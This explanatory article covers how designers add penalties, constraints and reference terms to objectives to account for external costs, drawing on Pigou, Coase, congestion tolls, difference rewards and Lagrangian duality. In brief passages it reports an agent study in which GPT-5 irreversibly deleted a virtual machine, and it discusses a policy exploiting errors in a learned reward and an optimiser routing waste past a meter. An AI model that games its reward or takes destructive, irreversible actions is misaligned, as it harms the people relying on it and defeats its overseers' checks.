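# Encoding global costs in an optimiser's objective with penalties and constraints

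## What it means to put a global cost into an objective

An optimiser is any process that selects actions or designs because they score highly on an objective, the function that assigns the scores. A firm that ranks its production plans by profit is an optimiser, and so is a training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until the network earns more reward. The objective usually measures a local gain, the benefit its designers built the optimiser to produce, such as output, clicks or points in a game, and omits most other effects of the chosen action. A global cost is harm to the wider system that the local gain does not measure. "Global" is a relative term, so a fishery two miles downstream of a factory belongs to the wider system if the factory's accounts contain nothing about fish.

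Designers who know about a global cost can write it into the objective. The resulting hybrid objective combines the local gain with a penalty, a constraint or a term that favours familiar behaviour. Economists were working on the same problem long before anyone trained a neural network.

### Externalities and side effects

The classic treatment of this problem is *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), in which the economist Arthur Pigou compared the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, with its social net product, which also counts the effects on everyone else. For example, factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and makes townspeople pay for extra washing and artificial light, but the factory's books don't record these costs. Similarly, a landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the next farm. Where the two products differ, self-interest leads investors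 to invest the wrong amount. The buyer and seller cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the injured person is not a party to it. Pigou thought the state could close the gap, most obviously with "bounties and taxes". For tangled cases such as the layout of a town, he added direct controls, such as limits on the height and density of buildings. His proposals therefore included both penalties, in the form of taxes on harm, and constraints, in the form of building limits.

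Economists now call an uncharged effect of this kind an externality. Pigou never used the word; Paul Samuelson apparently coined it in the 1950s, according to Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*. *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* (Medema, 2020) traces the idea back before Pigou to Malthus, Mill and Sidgwick. Lagueux thinks economists have never agreed on a definition because the term covers whatever the market leaves out, so its scope depends on how one conceives of the market. Global costs are likewise whatever the objective leaves out, so what counts as one depends on what the objective already contains. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, apply the definition to learning agents almost word for word, replacing market transactions with the agent's own reward.

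*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but nobody can list everything else the robot might damage, such as walls and electrical sockets. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an optimiser may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage. The paper calls such disruptions negative side effects.

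Externalities and side effects overlap but are not the same. An externality must affect someone's interests, while a side effect is any change in the surroundings that the task did not call for. Breaking a vase that nobody wants is a side effect, but it harms no one. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and they see no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The proxy is attractive because a designer can try to measure change without first finding out what every affected person wants.

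*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) judges effects by the agents they affect, because an effect that is good for one agent may be bad for another. It adds to an agent's reward the future return that others can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, and weights each part by a "caring coefficient". The agent ignores others if their coefficient is zero, and works only for them if its own is zero. In one variant, the added term falls when others end up worse off than they started but does not rise when they end up better off, which makes it close to the idea of a negative side effect.

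Some accidents come from an agent's mistakes rather than from a fault in its objective. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) considers only side effects that would still occur if the agent found the best possible policy for the reward as written. The same test can be applied to incidents. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a study of AI agents working with business software, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine during tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If this was a blunder, a more competent agent would not repeat it, but if the objective gave the machine no weight, even a more competent agent would delete it whenever that helped. Rewriting the objective addresses only the second possibility, and the word "mistakenly" suggests the first.

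### Three ways to write the objective

Let *x* stand for whatever the optimiser chooses, *G*(*x*) for the local gain and *C*(*x*) for the measured global cost. The penalised form is:

maximise *G*(*x*) − λ · *C*(*x*)

The penalty coefficient λ (lambda) is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much local gain one unit of measured cost offsets. If gain is measured in dollars and cost in tonnes of waste, λ is a price in dollars per tonne. Setting λ = 0 removes the cost term and leaves the original objective.

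The constrained form is:

maximise *G*(*x*) subject to *C*(*x*) ≤ *c*

Here *c* is the constraint level, the most measured cost the designer allows. Below *c*, the cost doesn't count against a solution, and above *c*, no gain can compensate for it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, contrast this level with a penalty coefficient. The level limits the cost in its own units, so anyone who measures the cost can check whether the limit is met. The coefficient sets only the rate at which cost is traded against gain, and the resulting amount of cost depends on the rest of the problem.

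The reference form needs no measurement of the cost:

maximise *G*(π) − β · *D*(π, π₀)

The optimiser now chooses a policy π (pi), a rule that gives an agent's actions, or their probabilities, in each situation. The reference policy π₀ is one the designer trusts or at least knows well. *D* measures how far π departs from π₀, and β (beta) sets how heavily the objective penalises that departure. The designer expects unmeasured harm to be rarer near familiar behaviour than far from it.

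For language models, *D* is usually the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over outputs sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference spreads its probability evenly over eight answers and the new policy spreads it evenly over four of them. Each of those four answers is then twice as likely as under the reference, so the divergence is log 2, which is one bit or about 0.69 nats.

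*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early use in language models. It trained a model on a reward learned from human judgements and used the penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the now-standard reason for the penalty, that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it.

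Impact penalties have a similar form. In the version Lindner and colleagues give, the designer subtracts λ times the deviation of the world's state from a baseline, which is the state that some default behaviour, such as doing nothing, would have produced. This penalty compares states of the world, whereas the KL divergence compares policies.

### A factory and a river

For example, suppose a factory gains 10*q* − *q*²/2 from making *q* units, and its waste does *q*²/2 of damage to people downstream. The gain from each extra unit falls from 9.5 for the first to 0.5 for the tenth, while the damage it adds rises from 0.5 to 9.5.

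An owner who counts only the gain makes 10 units, because each additional unit increases the gain up to that point. The gain and the damage are then both 50, so the net social value is zero. Subtracting the damage from the gain gives a net value of 10*q* − *q*², which peaks at 25 when *q* = 5, with a gain of 37.5 and damage of 12.5.

If a regulator charges the owner a fixed sum *t* per unit, the owner stops when the gain from the next unit, 10 − *q*, equals *t*. This happens at *q* = 10 − *t*.

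| Charge per unit | Output | Gain | Damage | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 45.5 | 24.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The charge does not enter the net value, because it only moves money from the owner to the regulator. A charge of 5 per unit reaches the joint optimum, where damage rises at a rate of 5 per extra unit. The usual rule is to set such a tax equal to that rate. A cap of 5 units reaches the same point. If the regulator loosened the cap slightly, the owner would gain at a rate of 5 per extra unit. This rate is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, and it equals the charge. The river is equally clean either way, but the charge takes 25 of the owner's 37.5, while the cap takes nothing.

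A coefficient has no meaning on its own, because its correct value depends on what the regulator measures. Here it is 5 per unit of output but 1 per unit of damage, since 10*q* − *q*²/2 − 1 · *q*²/2 also peaks at *q* = 5.

The reference form can work here without an instrument in the river. If the reference is a past output of 4, the objective becomes the gain minus β(*q* − 4)²/2. The owner then makes 7 units when β = 1 and 5 units when β = 5. As β grows further, output approaches 4, where the net value is 24. But if the reference were 9, no value of β would bring output below 9, and the net value at an output of 9 is only 9. The penalty only moves output from 10 towards the reference, so if the reference is above 5, no value of β can produce the best output, which is 5.

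### What the designer has to know

Every figure above assumed a regulator who knew the whole problem. That knowledge has four parts, and they can fail separately.

Someone has to know which costs exist before they can be put into the objective. Suppose the factory's smoke also costs a nearby village 3 per unit and nobody has told the regulator. The best output is then 3.5, with a net value of 12.25, but the charge of 5 that looked perfect gives a net value of only 10. Measurements taken in the river would not reveal the mistake. The objective can also include too many costs, because a loss to one party is not always a cost to the whole. Pigou warned against counting the losses of firms whose equipment a better method makes obsolete, because buyers gain at least as much through lower prices. If those losses counted, railways would have owed compensation to the canals.

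The regulator then has to measure the cost. If an instrument records only half the damage and the regulator charges 1 per unit of recorded damage, the owner makes about 6.7 units and the net value falls to 22.2. Doubling the coefficient would correct this exactly, but only if the regulator knew that the instrument missed half the damage.

Measurement cannot determine how much weight the cost should get. Someone who thinks harm to the river should count double would want 3⅓ units, based on the same readings. But an error in the weight can have the same effect on the optimiser's behaviour as an error in measurement. Halving either the correct coefficient or the correct reading gives 6.7 units, so the regulator cannot tell from the output alone which one to fix.

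Finally, the designer has to predict how the optimiser will respond. If the first units were worth nearly 14 to the owner instead of 10, the charge of 5 would lead to an output of 9 units, when the best output is 7. A cap would hold output at 5, which is too low. Whether the charge or the cap produces the smaller error depends on the slopes of the gain and the damage. The owner may also have options that the formula leaves out, such as a pipe that carries the waste past the meter. And the arithmetic applies to an optimiser that finds the exact maximum of the regulator's objective, which a trained neural network need not do.

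### Convexity

The factory was an easy case because its two curves have convenient shapes. Plotted against output, the damage curve starts out flat and bends upwards, because each further unit does more harm than the last. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below the curve. The gain curve is shaped like a dome, because each further unit brings in less than the last. It is concave, which means that a line joining any two points on it never passes above the curve.

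Subtracting a bowl-shaped cost from a dome-shaped gain leaves another dome, here with a single peak. An optimiser that takes only small steps uphill will find that peak from any starting point. Ramirez and colleagues state the general result for minimising a loss, which is the negative of the gain. If the loss and the cost are both convex, and a Lagrange multiplier exists at the constrained optimum, then using that multiplier as the penalty coefficient means the constrained optimum also minimises the penalised loss. They add that the multiplier is rarely known and that deep learning problems are seldom convex.

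This convenience disappears if the river responds differently to waste. Suppose each of the first three units does 12 of damage, by which time every fish is dead, and further waste does no harm. The damage curve now rises steadily and then stays flat, so a straight line from its start to its far end passes below the corner. Net value starts at zero with no output, falls to −10.5 at three units, then climbs to 14 at ten. It has peaks at zero and ten units, and an optimiser that starts at two units and takes small uphill steps will shut the factory down.

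The regulator also can't identify the better outcome by setting the charge equal to the damage from the next unit, because both charges satisfy that rule. At zero output, the next unit would do 12 of damage, and a charge of 12 leads to zero output. At ten units, the next unit would do no damage, and a charge of zero leads to an output of ten. One outcome is worth 14 and the other nothing, but the regulator has to add up the total gain and total damage at each to learn this.

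## Charging many local optimisers for their effect on the whole

The factory had one owner, so the regulator had only one objective to correct. Other systems contain thousands of optimisers, each pursuing its own gain and affecting what the others can get. In road traffic, the standard example, drivers who minimise their own travel time slow down everyone else on the same road.

### Two roads

*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits Pigou with an example in which two roads connect the same two towns. The first road always takes one hour. The second takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road takes no longer than the first even when every driver uses it, so drivers who care only about their own time all choose it. The average trip then takes one hour.

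If a fraction *x* take the second road, the average time is:

(1 − *x*) · 1 + *x* · *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²

The average is lowest at *x* = ½, where it is 0.75 hours. Half the drivers still take an hour, and the other half take 30 minutes. But the even split won't last if drivers choose freely, because anyone on the first road could save nearly half an hour by switching.

A toll on the second road, worth half an hour of a driver's time, makes the split stable. With half the drivers on that road, each spends 0.5 hours travelling and pays a toll worth another 0.5, which together equal the hour spent on the first road. Drivers can still choose the second road and may treat the toll as a price, as people sometimes treat fines. Counting the toll, every driver still gives up the equivalent of one hour, as before. The whole saving of 0.25 hours per driver goes into the toll revenue, so drivers benefit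 only if the collector returns the money or spends it on them.

### The price of anarchy

Drivers are at a Nash equilibrium when no driver can do better by changing only their own route. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any arrangement could achieve. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) credits the measure to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999, and the name to Papadimitriou in 2001. For the two roads, the price of anarchy is 1 divided by 0.75, or 4/3.

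Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that no network with linear delays can do worse than this, however many roads it has. Linear means that each road's delay is *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are not negative. The proof also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

The proof builds up the best routing in two steps. The first step halves the selfish traffic on every road. With linear delays, this gives the lowest total delay for half the drivers, which is at least a quarter of the total under selfish routing. The second step adds the other half of the drivers. Adding one more driver to a road with halved traffic raises the total delay by 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b*, which equals *ax* + *b*, the delay on that road under selfish routing. The second step therefore adds at least half the selfish total. The best routing's total delay is then at least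 three quarters of the selfish total, so the selfish total is at most 4/3 of the best.

The bound fails for steeper delays. Suppose the second road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers all still use it, and each takes an hour. The best routing moves about a fifth of them to the first road and cuts the average to 0.28 hours, which makes the ratio about 3.5. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio grows without limit as the power rises. Real traffic may be much less wasteful. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore that places an upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the ratio.

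### What each driver should pay

The toll of half an hour follows from a general rule. If a road's delay is ℓ(*x*), then adding a little more traffic raises the total travel time at the rate:

ℓ(*x*) + *x* · ℓ′(*x*)

The first term is the new driver's own delay, which that driver bears anyway. The second is the extra delay for everyone already on the road, and the driver should pay a toll equal to it. On the second road ℓ(*x*) = *x*, so the toll is *x*, or 0.5 at the even split. Roughgarden and Tardos restate a result from the 1950s that extends the rule to whole networks. If *x* · ℓ(*x*) is convex for every road, a routing minimises total time exactly when it is an equilibrium for drivers who face both terms.

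To see the rule with whole cars, suppose each car's travel time on a road, in minutes, equals the number of cars on it. Nine cars take nine minutes each, 81 in total, and ten cars take ten minutes each, 100 in total. The tenth car adds 19 minutes. Its driver bears ten of them, and the other nine drivers lose one minute each, so the toll is nine minutes' worth. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) gives the general formula for the toll, (*x* − 1) · (ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* − 1)), where *x* is the number of cars and ℓ(*x*) is the time each takes.

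A planner doesn't have to work out the best routing in advance. If the toll on the second road always equals the current *x*, drivers compare *x* + *x* with 1 and settle at the even split. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) credits the economist William Sandholm with a scheme of this kind, which charges for the actual congestion in each period. His scheme requires all drivers to value time equally. The paper adapts it to drivers who value time differently, but the planner in its version has to know their preferences.

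*Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulated a toll on agents that were still learning which route to take. Its network is based on Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut slows everyone down because too many drivers use it. Without a toll, half the agents used the middle route and the average payoff was −8.5. A toll that rose with traffic on that route emptied it and raised the average payoff to −8. The designers didn't need to know exactly how the agents weighed tolls against time.

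Subsidies can also change what agents learn. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates a reinforcement learning agent whose own objective is only to reach a goal quickly. The agent can choose a fast move that pollutes, a slower move or a detour that cleans up pollution. With a simple subsidy, it learns to take the detour more often early on, and less pollution builds up.

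### Difference rewards

The tenth driver's effect on the system was the difference in total travel time with and without that driver. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer turned this comparison into a general reward for learning agents. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls it the "wonderful life utility" because it depends on what the system's score would have been if the agent had never existed. It is now more commonly called a difference reward.

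Let *G* be the system score, *a* the agent's action and *o* the actions of all the others. Let *d* stand for the agent's absence, or for some default action. The agent's reward is:

*R*(*a*, *o*) = *G*(*a*, *o*) − *G*(*d*, *o*)

If the agent switches from action *a* to action *b* while the others stay put, its reward changes by:

*R*(*b*, *o*) − *R*(*a*, *o*) = [*G*(*b*, *o*) − *G*(*d*, *o*)] − [*G*(*a*, *o*) − *G*(*d*, *o*)]
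= *G*(*b*, *o*) − *G*(*a*, *o*)

The default term cancels, so a switch changes the agent's reward and the system score by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general version, in which the designer may subtract anything that doesn't depend on the agent's own move. Marginal-cost tolls fit this pattern. If *G* is minus the total travel time, the tenth driver's reward is −100 + 81 = −19, a loss of ten for the driver's own minutes and nine for the toll.

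Giving every agent the whole of *G* as its reward would align them just as well, since that amounts to subtracting zero. But an agent among a thousand others would see its reward rise and fall mostly because of what the others did. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* argues that subtracting the default term removes some of this noise, so the agent can more easily tell what its own action did. The default can also be the agent's average behaviour instead of its absence. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this version the "aristocrat utility" and finds it easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

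### Finding out what would have happened

To compute a difference reward, the designer needs the system's score and the score it would have had if the agent had acted differently. In the two-road example, a formula gives both. In most systems, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes, the designer must either rerun the events with the agent's action changed or estimate the second score with a model.

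A team of language models that communicate only through text can be rerun, which is rarely possible for events in the physical world. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a method called C3 on such teams in *The Trace Is the State*. In the smallest team, one model writes a plan and another uses it to write a solution, which is graded. To value a message, C3 resets the transcript to just before it, samples alternative messages from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish from each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

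With four runs per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with reference rankings based on 16 separate runs. The correlation between two such reference rankings was only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation it could reach. A critic, which is a network that learns to predict rewards, reached 0.29 after training on the same runs. Chen and colleagues then used C3's credit to train a two-agent team. Over five training seeds, the team scored 8.28 points higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 than one trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the rival methods. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, which relies on a critic.

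These results depend on the transcript containing everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has changed a live database, resetting the text won't restore the database, so the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues also warn against using absence as the default. Deleting a message gives later agents an input they would not normally see, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent there at all. Because of the cancellation above, this doesn't change which message an agent should prefer, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

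Computation is another limit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that C3 needs more computation as the transcript gets longer and the number of messages grows. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls for difference rewards to stop agents from free-riding on their teammates, but it describes the direct method as too computationally demanding for long texts and uses baselines that need less computation.

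### Agents can settle on a bad equilibrium

Even exact difference rewards only guarantee that each agent's choice is right given what the others are doing. Suppose two warehouse robots can use an old radio channel or a new one. They move 10 pallets an hour if both use the new channel, 6 if both use the old one and none if they differ. When both use the old channel, a robot that switches alone cuts the system score from 6 to 0 and its own difference reward by 6, so both stay on the old channel. This resembles the river with two peaks, where small steps uphill could end at the lower one.

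*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes related failures among learning agents. Agents that share a single payoff may fail to coordinate when several joint plans are equally good, because each agent chooses separately, while a central planner could pick one plan for all of them. In some other games, noisy independent learners settle on the equilibrium that is less risky for each learner instead of the one that gives everyone a higher payoff.

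Marginal-cost tolls guarantee that every equilibrium is optimal when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and total travel time is convex. The guarantee is weaker with a finite number of drivers, so *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* compares tolls by how bad their worst equilibrium could be. It finds that this worst case improves as drivers become more satisfied with the routes they have.

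### Correcting one cost while another remains

Now suppose the first road passes through a village, and each driver on it does harm there worth 0.8 hours of travel time. Nobody charges for this harm. Per driver, the costs are:

| Toll on the second road | Share using it | Travel time | Harm to the village | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
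| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.15 |

The toll of 0.5 still minimises travel time, but it sends half the drivers through the village and leaves people worse off overall than no toll would. The best toll is now 0.1, and any toll above 0.2 is worse than none. A difference reward would lead to the same mistake if its system score left out the village.

This is an instance of the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. The best possible outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once, such as a correct charge for every externality. If one of them cannot hold, satisfying another may raise or lower welfare. Lipsey (2017) explains in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* that the result concerns the maximum of any function. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* uses this generality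 to extend the theorem well beyond economic policy.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied that governments should tax heavy polluters even if they know nothing about how the tax interacts with other faults in the economy. Lipsey agrees that governments shouldn't wait until they have worked out the best policy for the whole economy. But he rejects Ng's further claim that moving to the full textbook tax without this knowledge can be expected to raise welfare. In the village, for example, a small toll helps but the full toll does damage.

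### Coase's objection

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that taxing whoever causes a harm often leads to undesirable results. Economists usually ask how to restrain the person who does the harm, but restraining that person is also harmful. If cattle trample a neighbour's crops, either the farmer loses crops or the rancher loses cattle, and the question is which loss is smaller.

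In Coase's example, adding a third steer to a herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, so keeping it still costs him $3. If bargaining is free, the herd is the same size under either rule, and only the distribution of money changes.

Bargaining can also lead to a cheaper solution than a smaller herd. Suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, and cattle destroy $3 of the crop. If the rancher pays for the damage, the farmer's profit is $2. The rancher would pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave the field empty, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Coase concluded that there would be too little cattle-raising if the rancher had to pay for the damage and the two could not make this deal. An optimiser given a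 difference reward can miss the same opportunity, because the harm is calculated with everyone else's actions held fixed.

The usual reply is that bargaining is expensive, and Coase himself called free bargaining a "very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When this costs more than the parties would gain from a deal, they won't make one, and whom the law first gave the rights to affects the outcome. Coase listed direct regulation as one alternative for problems such as smoke, which can affect vast numbers of people. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, traces the long controversy over what Coase's argument proves and develops a version that holds as a matter of economic logic.

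Bargaining is more practical for a farmer and a rancher than for drivers in traffic. A thousand drivers form 499,500 pairs, and each driver's choice of road affects everyone else on it. A toll replaces those negotiations with one collector, a count of the cars and an estimate of what the drivers' time is worth.

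## When a penalty and a constraint give the same answer, and when they do not

A charge of 5 per unit and a cap of 5 units led the factory to the same output. For problems structured like the factory's, some charge always gives the same result as a given cap. For others, including many in neural network training, there may be no penalty coefficient that gives the same result as a constraint. Even when a charge and a cap match, their effects differ if the designer is unsure what the optimiser stands to gain.

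### The Lagrangian

Suppose the regulator limits the factory's damage *C*(*q*) to *c*, instead of limiting its output. The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price:

*L*(*q*, λ) = *G*(*q*) − λ · (*C*(*q*) − *c*)

*Lagrange dual problem* explains the formula using the example of a firm that can exceed its limit by paying λ per excess unit, and can sell any unused allowance at the same price. The term λ*c* doesn't depend on the output *q*, so the *q* that maximises the Lagrangian also maximises the penalised objective *G* − λ*C*.

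At the best permitted output *q*, a little more production adds gain at the rate *G*′(*q*) and damage at the rate *C*′(*q*). An extra unit of permitted damage is therefore worth *G*′(*q*)/*C*′(*q*) to the owner. This ratio is the multiplier, and it is the penalty per unit of damage that matches the limit. For the factory it is (10 − *q*)/*q*.

| Limit on damage | Output | Gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
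| 2 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 32 | 8 | 48 | 0.25 |
| 50 or more | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Raising the limit from 12.5 to 12.6 increases the owner's gain by about 0.1, which matches a multiplier of 1. Once the limit reaches 50, raising it further doesn't increase the owner's gain, so the multiplier is zero.

A simple argument shows when such a price exists. At any output within the limit, the owner has either spare allowance to sell or none, so the Lagrangian is at least as high as the gain. For any price, the maximum of the Lagrangian is therefore a ceiling on what the owner can gain within the limit. With a limit of 12.5, the ceiling at price λ is 50/(1 + λ) + 12.5λ. It is 50 at a price of zero, 37.5 at a price of 1, and about 41.7 at a price of 2. The ceiling at a price of 1 equals the owner's gain under the limit.

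Every problem has this ceiling, but in some problems even the lowest ceiling is above the constrained optimum, and then no price can replace the limit. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives a condition that rules out such a gap. The problem must be convex, which here means a dome-shaped gain and a bowl-shaped cost, and at least one choice must keep the cost strictly below the limit. The factory meets the condition because it can shut down.

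Ramirez and colleagues prove the convex result using slopes. When the penalty coefficient equals the multiplier, the penalised objective has zero slope at the constrained optimum. Because the penalised objective is dome-shaped, its slope is zero only at its top, so the constrained optimum also maximises it.

It may not be the only maximum, though. If each unit of output were worth 2 and did 1 unit of damage, a damage limit of 3 would give an output of 3 and a multiplier of 2. But with a penalty coefficient of 2, the gain and the penalty cancel at every output, so the owner has no reason to prefer 3 units to 300.

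### Every penalty enforces some limit

The reverse result does not need convexity. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that any choice that maximises a penalised objective also solves the constrained problem whose limit equals that choice's cost. Suppose another choice had a higher gain and no more cost. Its penalty would be no larger, so its penalised score would be higher, and the first choice could not have been the maximum.

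A designer who uses a penalty always enforces some limit, but learns which one only after solving the problem. Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but he admitted that it might not find one. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* (1965) disputed the label. It argued that in some simple non-convex cases, each penalised problem is easy to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation of the constrained optimum.

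Suppose a plant has three settings:

| Setting | Damage | Gain | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1 | 4 | 4 − λ |
| Full | 2 | 10 | 10 − 2λ |

With a damage limit of 1, the best setting is half. No penalty coefficient λ selects half, because it scores higher than off only if λ is below 4 and higher than full only if λ is above 6. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, note that many practical problems have no suitable multiplier, although some multiplier may come close enough to be useful.

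Brooks and Geoffrion also discuss letting the optimiser choose at random. If the plant runs at full capacity on half the days and stays off on the others, its average damage is 1 and its average gain is 5, which is better than running at half capacity every day. They think that if such a mixture is acceptable, the designer should have stated the problem in averages from the start. Whether it is acceptable depends on the river, since a single day at full capacity might kill the fish even if the average damage is within the limit.

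### An example with no correct coefficient

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no penalty coefficient works, even though the optimiser can choose any value in a range. The optimiser picks a number *x* between 0 and π/2 to minimise the loss cos *x*. The measured cost is sin *x*, with a limit of 0.5.

As *x* rises, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the cost rises from 0 to 1. The optimiser should increase *x* as far as the limit allows, to π/6, where the cost is exactly 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87.

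The penalised version minimises cos *x* + λ · sin *x*:

| λ | Total at 0 | Total at π/6 | Total at π/2 | Minimum at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0 and π/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

If the penalty coefficient is below 1, the optimiser goes to π/2 and incurs twice the permitted cost. If it is above 1, the optimiser stays at 0 and gets none of the improvement the limit would have allowed.

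The multiplier at the constrained optimum is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Using it as the coefficient makes π/6 the worst choice in the whole range. The penalised objective has zero slope there, as in the convex case, but this function is dome-shaped, so π/6 is its maximum, and the optimiser is minimising.

### Why weighted sums miss part of the curve

The failure is easier to see on a graph where each possible choice is a point, with its measured cost on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. In the cosine example, the points form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin.

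All points with the same penalised total lie on a straight line, and the coefficient sets the line's slope. Minimising the total means sliding this line as far towards the corner as it can go while still touching the curve. On the quarter circle, the line always ends up touching one of the two ends. If the curve bowed towards the corner instead, the line would touch it somewhere in the middle, and changing the coefficient would move that point along the curve.

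A weighted sum can generally reach only the points where the curve would touch a string pulled tight beneath it, so no coefficient reaches the parts that bend inward. A constraint works whether or not the curve bends inward, because it is a vertical line at the permitted cost and the optimiser takes the lowest point on or to the left of it. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* uses the same picture to prove that multipliers exist in convex problems. In these problems, the best achievable loss is a convex function of the limit, so a straight line can touch its graph at any point without crossing it.

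The cosine example comes from *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021). They trained two models with the same losses and optimiser, changing only how the model's parameters affected its output. Tuning the coefficient worked for the model with a sagging curve, but for the one with a bulging curve it only changed how many starting points ended up at each end of the curve.

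A designer can't tell from the gain and cost formulas alone whether the trade-off curve is convex, because its shape also depends on the model. Degrave and Korshunova add that most real curves are convex in some places and concave in others, so a small change to the coefficient can make the result jump. Researchers who plot only the total loss will probably just conclude that the coefficient is sensitive and needs more tuning. The shape is also hard to check because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, finding the curve near the limit requires solving the constrained problem first.

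### Charging only for the excess

A fixed weighted sum penalises every unit of cost, including units within the limit. Classical penalty methods penalise only the excess over the limit, and Ramirez and colleagues exclude these methods from their criticism.

The quadratic version for the cosine example is:

minimise cos *x* + (τ/2) · max(0, sin *x* − 0.5)²

The minimum has a cost of 0.569 when τ (tau) is 10, 0.506 when τ is 100, and 0.5006 when τ is 1,000. The optimiser always goes slightly over the limit, because the square of a tiny excess is almost nothing. The designer therefore solves a series of problems with increasing values of τ, starting each from the previous answer.

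In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) apply this method to neural networks that must respect a limit on every training example. One of their tasks is to add watermarks to medical images without distorting any image too much. They let τ grow without limit and solve each problem more precisely than the last. Under standard assumptions, they prove that any point on which the series settles respects the limits and satisfies the slope conditions for an optimum, which a merely local optimum can also satisfy. Starting with a very large τ would not save time, because their bound on the number of training steps grows with τ.

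An exact penalty charges for the excess in proportion, without squaring it:

minimise cos *x* + *k* · max(0, sin *x* − 0.5)

For any *k* above √3 (about 1.73), the minimum is exactly π/6. Below the limit there is no penalty, so reducing the cost further saves nothing and the minimum does not move to 0. Above the limit, the penalty outweighs the fall in the loss. The factory equivalent is a fine on damage above 12.5. If the fine is more than 1 per unit of damage, the owner makes 5 units and pays nothing. The regulator can set the fine safely above the multiplier without knowing the multiplier precisely. However, the slope changes abruptly at the limit, which makes the function harder to minimise by small steps.

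The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian instead of to the loss alone:

minimise cos *x* + λ · (sin *x* − 0.5) + (τ/2) · (sin *x* − 0.5)²

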